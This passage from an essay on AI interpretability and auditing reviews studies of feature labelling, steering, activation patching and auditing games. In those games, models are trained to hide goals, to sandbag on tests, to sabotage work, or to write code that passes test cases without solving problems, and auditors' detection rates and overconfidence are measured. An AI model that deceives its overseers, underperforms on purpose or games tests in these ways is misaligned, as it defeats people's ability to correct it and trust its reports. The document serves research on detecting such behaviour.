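To label a feature, a person reads the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. If they all mention coffee, the label is "coffee". Dictionaries contain tens of thousands or even millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. A user can then steer the model being studied along a feature's direction.

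A feature's label describes the text that activates it. The effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's direction, so the label may not describe that effect.

Anthropic drew wide attention to such features in 2024, when it found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's examples. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk". With a "transit infrastructure" feature set to five times its maximum, the model answered "Walk across the bridge".

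### Coffee, coffins and a cup of poison

Ronge and his co-authors tested whether such results hold up more widely, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a public set of autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers. They first reproduced the basic findings. A feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when unsteered, but wrote about coffee when the feature was turned up. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one for regret and sadness that made the model continue cheerful prompts mournfully.

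Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff". Another, labelled as referring to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

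Similar labels did not mean similar behaviour. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels, and the researchers wrote a list of ten matching words or phrases for each. Only two of the five lists activated their matching feature more than the other four. Three features in different layers had identical labels, but they were active on different words and had different steering effects.

The layer and the strength also mattered. Steering tended to make the text chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. Even in the middle layers, turning up a feature did not always produce more of what its label described:

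| Feature's label | Start of the sentence | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | baseball | soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | a margarita | coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

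Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few failures this easy to find are a concern if people want to use steering for safety. The concern is fair, but the examples do not show how often steering fails, because the researchers were looking for problems. They also show only one continuation per setting, and the model's words are sampled partly at random. A small change to its activations could turn baseball into soccer even if the change had little to do with tennis.

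### Ten successes at a 60 per cent success rate

Hand-picked successes say just as little about how often steering works. Suppose the overseer's steered model refuses 60 per cent of the fraud requests it will receive. Of these requests, 40 per cent mention a bank, and the model refuses 99 per cent of them. It refuses only 34 per cent of the rest:

0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 34% = 60%

If all ten of her test requests mention a bank, the chance that the model refuses every one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. She will probably see ten refusals and have no reason to suspect that the model answers 40 per cent of fraud requests.

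If she had drawn ten requests at random from those the model will receive, the chance of ten refusals would have been 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even a random sample this small would almost certainly have included a failure. She needs a larger sample to estimate the success rate. With 60 refusals in a random sample of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 to 69 per cent.

She can also get ten successes by testing more requests and keeping only the ones that worked. At a 60 per cent success rate, it takes about 17 random requests on average to collect ten refusals. Someone shown only those ten cannot tell that about seven others failed.

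### Features chosen by AI agents

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) measured steering on prompts that the person or agent choosing the feature had not picked. They gave ten AI agents 20 tasks. Each task was to find the feature that best represented a concept, such as Portuguese, cats or tax filing, in dictionaries of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote their own test texts, saw which features were active, and submitted one feature per task.

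The researchers then scored how well each feature separated texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones such as an English text about Portuguese. A score of 100 means the feature was more active on every text about the concept than on any other text, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

For steering, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the output. The score is the increase in this rating over a baseline, as a percentage of the four points. The baseline is either the unsteered model or a random direction of the same size, whichever produced more of the concept. The score therefore measures the average size of the effect, not how often steering worked.

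| Who chose the features | Separating texts | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 (best at separating) | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Grok 4.6 (best at steering) | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest on both) | 83.36 | 20.54 |

A separation score of 92.91 means that, about 96 per cent of the time, Kimi K3's features were more active on a text about the concept than on one that wasn't. But the best steering score corresponds to an increase of only about 1.3 points out of 4, and even the experts' features achieved only about 2.3.

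The agents chose features from the texts that activate them, which is also how people label features, and could not try steering before they submitted one. Their low scores are therefore evidence about that way of choosing features rather than a sign that the agents are bad at steering. The experts had an advantage on separation because they had used the test texts when choosing their features.

The Portuguese task shows how much the two measures can differ. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that ranked about 643rd in the dictionary for activity on Portuguese text, while the experts' feature ranked 13th. Sol's feature still steered slightly better, scoring 88.75 against 85. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that had been more active on an English sentence than on its Portuguese translation, and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

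Good test texts can expose a misleading label before anyone steers. In the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature with an activation of 33 on a sentence about cats, then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25. The agent rejected the feature because it was responding to the letters "cat", which testing only sentences about cats would not have revealed.

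### Patterns that depend on the dataset

People can also read a convincing meaning into a direction that has none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single numbers in the last layer of BERT, an older language model. They ran many sentences through the model and read the ten for which a given number was highest.

For number 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash, which suggested the label "song titles". When the researchers repeated the test with Wikipedia, the top sentences described events on particular dates. With novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections could have confidently labeled the number, but the label would not have fit the top sentences from the other two.

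Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets chosen using single numbers, 82 per cent of those chosen using random directions through the activations, and 14 per cent of those drawn at random. A sham tool built from random directions could therefore look meaningful.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in one have little in common with those in another. The researchers recommend checking a label on several collections.

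### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find more meaningful directions than single numbers, but their features can also get good labels for the wrong reasons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language.

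A language model labelled a sample of features from each network, then used the labels to judge which highlighted words had really activated a feature. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

One likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "papers" or "small". The labels can make these features seem more sophisticated than they are. The language model labelled one feature as being about individuals or entities with authority over something, but the feature was active on "Stark", and its top examples were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark.

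Heap and colleagues found that in later layers, features of trained models were active on a wider range of words and seemed more abstract, while those of random networks mostly stuck to one or a few words. They do not conclude, then, that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. But a high label score shows that someone can predict when a feature is active, not that the model learned the concept in the label.

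### A patch through a dormant pathway

Changing the model's activations might seem to settle whether a direction matters, but a successful patch can mislead too. The problem arises when a tool copies only part of an activation, unlike PatchLens, which copies all of it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a network small enough to check by hand. For an input *x*, the network computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then its output:

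output = 2 × second number + third number

The output always equals *x*, which comes from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it, but is always zero.

With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). With an input of 3, they are (3, 0, 3). Suppose a researcher patches from the second run into the first, but only along the direction in which the first two numbers rise equally. The runs differ by 2 in the first number and by 0 in the second, so the patch adds their average, 1, to both numbers. The hidden numbers become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

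The network now behaves as if its input had been 3, even though the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch switched on a normally dormant number, using a difference in another number that has no effect. The researcher might mistakenly conclude that this direction carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Patching one direction in part of a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching that whole part increased it by 8 per cent. When the researchers removed the portion of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5 per cent. A direction elsewhere in the model kept most of its effect under the same check, falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, so patching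 along a direction does not always mislead.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its patches. The small network partly supports the first objection because, as Makelov's team acknowledges, describing the network's hidden numbers along different axes can make the misleading direction look like the real one. The team argues that doing this in GPT-2 would be much less natural, because it would mix separate parts of the model.

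More recent work offers a check that does not require settling this dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, patching everything raises the output by 2. The third number contributes 2, the misleading direction 2, and the remaining direction −2. Patching only the first two parts would raise the output by 4, twice as much as patching everything.

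Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect tend to choose parts like these and leave out whatever would cancel them. In one film-review example, a direction found this way moved a model's answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared. A dramatic result from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence than a modest one, and researchers should compare it with the result of patching the whole activation.

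### Features that hold up

The best argument for steering is that it tests a feature's label in a way that reading examples cannot. If a feature labelled "baseball" was active on one collection's baseball posts only by coincidence, turning it up should not make the model write about baseball in response to unrelated requests. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

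Jørgensen and Hansen were responding to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark on which simple methods steered better than sparse autoencoders. They suspected that this was partly due to poor labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, steered with each feature on 20 instructions, and had a language model rate the results.

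For several forums, these features did about as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with less compute, had done in the benchmark. Asking the model to include the topic still worked better. By contrast, 100 randomly chosen features with their published labels did about as poorly as the benchmark had reported. The good results depended little on a filter that favoured features with a strong influence on the output. So for well-matched features, the texts that activate a feature can be a good guide to what it does.

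This seems to conflict with the results for the AI agents, whose features separated texts well but steered weakly. The amount of evidence may explain part of the difference. The agents wrote between about 30 and 115 texts per task on average, while Jørgensen and Hansen required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts and compared those posts with the rest of the forum. They also kept only the best matches, so their results show that some features are reliable, but they don't show that a typical feature is.

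Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature from 20 settings, because features differ in how much steering they need. An overseer who tunes the strength with a slider could get ten successes just by adjusting it until her ten prompts work. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided this by using some of the responses to choose each strength and others to score it.

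## Models with planted flaws

Researchers can't tell whether an overseer is right about where a model fails unless they know the answer themselves, and for most large models nobody does. They can avoid this problem by planting a flaw and seeing whether people find it. Kaur and colleagues hid faults in census data, and other researchers have built the flaw into the AI system itself.

### A system that could not see colour

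In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) planted a flaw that should be easy to spot. Their AI systems answered questions about images and briefly explained each answer. For half of the questions, the system received the image in greyscale, while participants saw it in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers used only questions that the system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so they could attribute the mistakes to the missing colour.

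One question was what season a photograph showed. Given the colour version, a system answered summer, because the grass was green and the trees cast shadows. Given the greyscale version, it answered autumn, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The greyscale image contained no green, and the system had probably inferred the colour from the word "trees".

Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the explanations. Each judged 32 items, rating the system's abilities from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for greyscale items, across the four pairings of system and image collection.

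| The system... | Answers only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Every rating rose, including the one for colours, which should have fallen or stayed the same if the explanations had exposed the flaw. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent whether or not it is.

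Some of the increase may have been justified, since the systems could still see shapes. People who saw explanations were no worse at telling which ability was missing. They rated colour recognition 0.37 points below the average of the other three abilities, compared with 0.26 points for people who saw only answers. The explanations weakened people's suspicions but didn't convince them that the system could see colour, since a rating of 2.20 out of 5 is still low.

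Participants judged a mix of systems, some with colour input and some without, so they had little chance to get to know any one of them. The explanations were also sentences the systems wrote, and systems without colour input still mentioned colours. Examining the systems' internals might have revealed more.

### A cue that nobody mentioned

An overseer often doesn't know what kind of flaw to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to the class paired with that cue more than 85 per cent of the time.

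They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible irrelevant cues. People saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the important pixels, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had influenced it most.

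| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the explanations tested, only the concept scores led people to reject the flawed model, and only after a warning about the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods are of little use for detecting a cue that the user does not already suspect.

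However, the explanations did not make people more confident in the flawed model. Unwarned people rated it 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Those who saw training images were just as doubtful about the sound model, so their doubt does not show that they had noticed a flaw.

A heat map can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one, so a person who does not suspect the tag may never look at the right image. Even if they do, the map can mislead them, because in separate tests heat maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests more optimistically that some explanations can reveal unsuspected cues, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this. But the score measures the information in an explanation, which a person may still overlook.

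### Teams looking for a hidden goal

Experts with more time and better tools might do better. In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Did you lie?* (2026), the researchers had trained it to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to refuse to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

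With four teams and one model, it is hard to tell how much any tool contributed. People also can't replay the same game, because they already know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers therefore gave the game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13 per cent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

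Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. An overseer without access to the training data would therefore lack one of the two most useful sources. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models.

In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent tested this, found that it was right and wrote "BINGO!" Testing a suspicion in this way is a sensible use of internals, but the agents also tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and confirming that the model recommends bottled water too often does not by itself identify the goal behind that behavior.

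### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools had a second model write many varied prompts and did not use model internals. The most successful of them raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

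Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less thoroughly against confessing. On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

The worst result came from a steering tool that showed the agent the model's normal reply next to one steered towards honesty. The success rate fell to 22.3 per cent because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A person using a steering slider could make the same mistake, since a sudden confession is hard to ignore. Another steering direction, which the researchers built from prompts that draw out confessions, was among the more helpful tools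 that used model internals, so steering in general is not the problem.

Even accurate information did not always help the agent. One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to test cases without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. With a model sceptical of AI regulation, features about regulation led the agent to the answer in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, while two of the prompting tools did so in 15.

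Results on medical models were similarly mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age, and had an AI agent look for them. All three internals tools helped the agent find the race bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, which suggests that much of its success came from reading what the models wrote.

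In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's internals help predict its decisions, separately from the model's own explanations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A rule might depend on three of ten facts about a request, such as its risk score. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave a false explanation and some were not trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

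This is close to asking an overseer to find a model boundary. When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any internals tool. When their explanations were wrong, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the connections behind an answer, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly showed which facts were in the request, not which ones determined the decision.

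### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model extra training on a narrow subject, which can make the flaw unusually easy to see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the originals. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training even on unrelated text. According to the paper, ordinary training, which covers many subjects at once, would probably leave much weaker signs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly argues that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can find a planted flaw.

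Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program in which a function called with the values 10 and 2 returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names of the function's two inputs apparently caused the mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 replies when they were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

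The researchers collected many such cases and asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, all of which had helped find planted flaws in earlier studies. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw often shows up as something out of place, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural flaw is usually already in the prompt. The tools' output tended to include both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. One tool, which describes activations in sentences, connected the two for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered.

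The agents could only read activations. The researchers ruled out steering and patching because these come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. The study is evidence against relying on a display of activations, but it did not test whether tinkering would have helped.

A model with a planted flaw may also not show it reliably. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model did. An auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, all 56 larger models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

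Planting flaws in models that already have irregularities makes the search more realistic. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) did this with models trained on real patient data. The auditor has to distinguish the planted error from ordinary noise, so reporting every irregularity is no use.

### How sure the auditors were

AuditBench counts a run as a success if one of ten guesses is right, but does not record how confident the agent was in each guess. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to find it. The results therefore can't show how often an auditor would declare a flawed model sound or report a flaw in a sound one.

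*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some models without planted flaws and had the auditors state their conclusions as probabilities. A team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or doing worse on tests than they could. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which score activations for signs of deception. In the second, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

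| Model | Sandbagging? | Credence after first phase | Credence after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". On average, the team put the probability that a model was sandbagging at 79 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the models were. The rules may have encouraged extreme answers, because winning required at least 90 per cent for every sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent for every sound one. But they don't explain why Cedar received the lowest figure.

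The probes gave strong signs of deception in Cedar on many tests. The team largely set them aside because it could not tell whether they had learned to detect the right thing, and relied on transcripts and prompts instead. These experts therefore put too little trust in the internals, although they had some reason for caution. Harmless habits of speech set off the probes on Baobab, and the team checked the probes on Oak and found that they did not work.

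A search for hidden ability can reassure people too much, as happened with Oak. In the second phase, the team found that training a model on one correct answer could reveal hidden ability, and this method exposed Cedar. The team ran out of time to try it on the only test where Oak was sandbagging. Yet the team's estimate of the probability that Oak was sandbagging on that test fell from 75 to 45 per cent.

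*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic game in which one experienced auditor, working with an AI agent, had two hours to classify five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work but had not been trained to hide it. The auditor got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each sound model. He found no clear sabotage in the sound models but still had some doubts about them, because they had misbehaved in other ways.

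The agent's reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, so someone who read only these summaries of about 2,100 transcripts could have cleared the other two. The agent had recorded incriminating conversations with both, which the auditor found by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

### When a search finds nothing

An overseer who thinks she has found a flaw can check by running the model again. If she finds nothing, she has no result to check, and the model may be deployed. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous after a search that finds nothing than after one that seems to find a flaw, and it can last until the model causes harm.

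How much a fruitless search should reassure her depends on how often such a search finds a flaw that is there. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw. Her search would find it 35.5 per cent of the time, like the AuditBench agent with chat alone, and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance that the model is flawed is:

(0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.8) ≈ 14%

Her search has lowered the chance that the model has a flaw from 20 to 14 per cent. The best AuditBench tool would have lowered it to about 10 per cent. But if she believes, after an afternoon with a vivid tool, that she would catch 95 per cent of flaws, she will put the chance at about 1 per cent.

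She might make this mistake even if she is modest about how well she understands the model, because the mistake depends on how good she thinks her search was. Hours of clicking through features or moving sliders can make a search feel thorough, but she still wouldn't know how many flaws she would have missed. To estimate that, she would have to search models whose flaws someone else knows, and even then she would overestimate how well her search works if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

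## How to design a study that separates understanding from the feeling of it

The auditors in the sandbagging game stated their conclusions as probabilities, and the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, so comparing the two could show where the auditors had been too sure. Most of the other studies lacked either probabilities or a suitable answer key.

| Study | Who chose the actions | Compared with | What counted as true | Measure of confidence | What it left open |
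|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household devices, Rozenblit and Keil | Researchers | The same people before explaining | No score; people re-rated themselves | Ratings from 1 to 7 | Whether the lower ratings were accurate |
| Watching a skill, Kardas and O'Brien | Researchers | One viewing instead of 20 | Actual performance | Predicted performance | How changing a system affects predictions about it |
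| Loan predictions, Chromik and colleagues | Participants | The same people at earlier stages | The model's predictions | Ratings from 1 to 7 | Whether the explanations raised the ratings |
| Defendants, Liu and colleagues | Participants | Static explanations | What defendants did | Ratings of usefulness | Whether people could predict the AI |
| Census data, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues | Participants, in two of five groups | No ready-made explanations | Facts about the data and model | Confidence in answers | Whether extra time explained the better answers |
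| Steering an image model, Labarta and colleagues | Participants | The same people before steering | Correct labels for the pictures | Remarks in interviews | Whether corrections would work on new pictures |
| PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues | Participants | Another interactive tool | A quiz on language models | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Whether people could predict this model |
| Live display, Karny and colleagues | Participants, by chatting | A plain list of traits | The tool's own scores | Ratings from 1 to 7 | Whether people could predict the replies |
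| Choosing features, Tan and colleagues | AI agents | Features chosen by experts | Ratings of the steered text | None | How sure a person would have been |
| Sandbagging, Taylor, Black and colleagues | Auditors | No other group | Which models were sandbagging | Probabilities | How much each tool contributed |

The studies in which people changed a model's activations by hand did not test whether those people could predict how the model would respond to new inputs. They also did not compare professional overseers who had a tool with others who had none. Researchers could do both with existing methods from other fields.

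### Four groups and one chatbot

Suppose a company has steered a chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud, and someone must decide whether to release it. Researchers give participants 40 minutes to get to know the chatbot and randomly assign them to four groups:

- Free tinkering: they write requests, see which labelled features are active, change any of them and read the new reply.
- Replay: they watch a recording of another person's tinkering session.
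- Sham tool: they use the same screen, but its readings and its "steered" replies carry no information about the chatbot.
- Prompting alone: they write requests and read the chatbot's ordinary replies.

People with the sham tool also see the chatbot's unaltered reply to each request, so they have the same kind of evidence as people who only write prompts. Any extra confidence must come from using the tool.

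The replay is a yoked control, in which each person receives the sequence of events that someone else produced. Both people see the same evidence, but only one of them chose it.

*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which some people decided which fictitious patients should get a drug, while others watched the same decisions and outcomes. The drug did nothing, but both groups came to believe in it about equally. Their beliefs depended more on how often patients received the drug than on who made the decisions. If the same holds for model internals, people who watch a replay of the tinkering will become about as overconfident as the people who did it.

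Acting can also help people learn. In *The influence of sense of agency on learning structured regularities*, active learners were more accurate than passive ones and felt more in control. According to *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, people who choose their own practice may do better because they choose a better sequence or because choosing itself helps. A yoked group, whose members practice sequences chosen by others, can help distinguish these explanations. If the sequence is what matters, the yoked group should do as well as the people who chose.

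Researchers also have to decide whose sessions to replay. *An In Vivo Study of Self-Regulated Study Sequencing in Introductory Psychology Courses* paired students with similar scores on an earlier test and gave one student in each pair the sequence of problems the other had chosen. This makes the comparison precise, but the student who chooses has to go first. *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation* avoided this delay by replaying recordings from people outside the trial. If researchers recorded some tinkering sessions in a pilot, they could run all four groups at once, but the replays would no longer exactly match the sessions in the trial.

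### Explanations that explain nothing

The sham group is necessary because people can feel they understand a system after receiving an empty explanation. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took the idea of using such explanations from an older experiment at a library photocopier. A researcher asked people to let them go first with a few pages, and 60 per cent agreed when given no reason, 94 per cent when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93 per cent when it was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

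Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of an app that recommended meals and asked them to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations and ten saw real ones, such as how the app used age and weight to calculate calories. The other ten saw placebo explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

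Eight of the ten people given placebo explanations agreed that they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in the placebo group and four in the real-explanation group chose it, but nobody in the group without explanations did. The groups were very small and everyone had a background in IT, but the results show why a study needs more than a group without explanations for comparison. Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo as a baseline for the same reason.

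Later experiments measured performance as well. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people given useful explanations scored higher on puzzles than people given placebos, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also found equivalent satisfaction despite substantial differences in performance. Asking people only whether they liked the explanations would have missed these differences.

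Placebo explanations do not always increase satisfaction or trust. In the first of these experiments, people who received them were not significantly more satisfied than people who received no explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A sham tool that looks like nonsense could therefore lower people's confidence and make the real tool seem to inflate it by comparison.

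### Building the sham tool

The sham tool can show feature readings from a different request. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with written explanations of energy forecasts. Judges became more confident whether the explanation was written for the right case or another one, but neither kind improved their accuracy. The judges were language models, so the result may not hold for people.

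The "steered" replies are harder to fake because participants write their own requests. A second language model could write these replies, given only the request, the feature's label and the slider position. If a participant turned up "refusal", it would write a refusal. This model would have no access to the chatbot, so participants couldn't learn from its replies what steering the chatbot would do.

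Such a sham would appear to succeed more often than the real tool, because real steering often fails. Researchers should make the sham fail about as often as the real tool did in the pilot. *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a trial of brain training. The control group sees feedback from another person's session, so both groups appear to succeed equally often. Otherwise, the group that saw more success might be more motivated and expect more from the training.

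People can feel in control of something they don't affect. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* found that people often reported control when their actions and outcomes happened to coincide. In Maaz, Dia and colleagues (2026), *Non-specific increase in alpha power during a neurofeedback session targeting its downregulation*, people tried to enlarge a circle on a screen by thought alone. For two groups of 30, the circle followed a rhythm in their brain activity, and for a third group it followed old recordings. All three groups felt about equally in control. The rhythm also grew stronger in all three, including the group whose circle grew only when the rhythm weakened. Without comparison groups, researchers could have mistaken an effect of time for an effect of training.

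The sham tool may also make people's forecasts worse, because its readings are wrong and some participants will believe them. If tinkerers forecast better than sham users, the real tool may have improved forecasts or the sham may have worsened them. Comparing both groups with the people who only wrote prompts would show which.

### Forecasts about new requests

After the 40 minutes, participants lose access to the tool, the replay and the chatbot. They all read the same 40 new requests and estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the chatbot will refuse each one.

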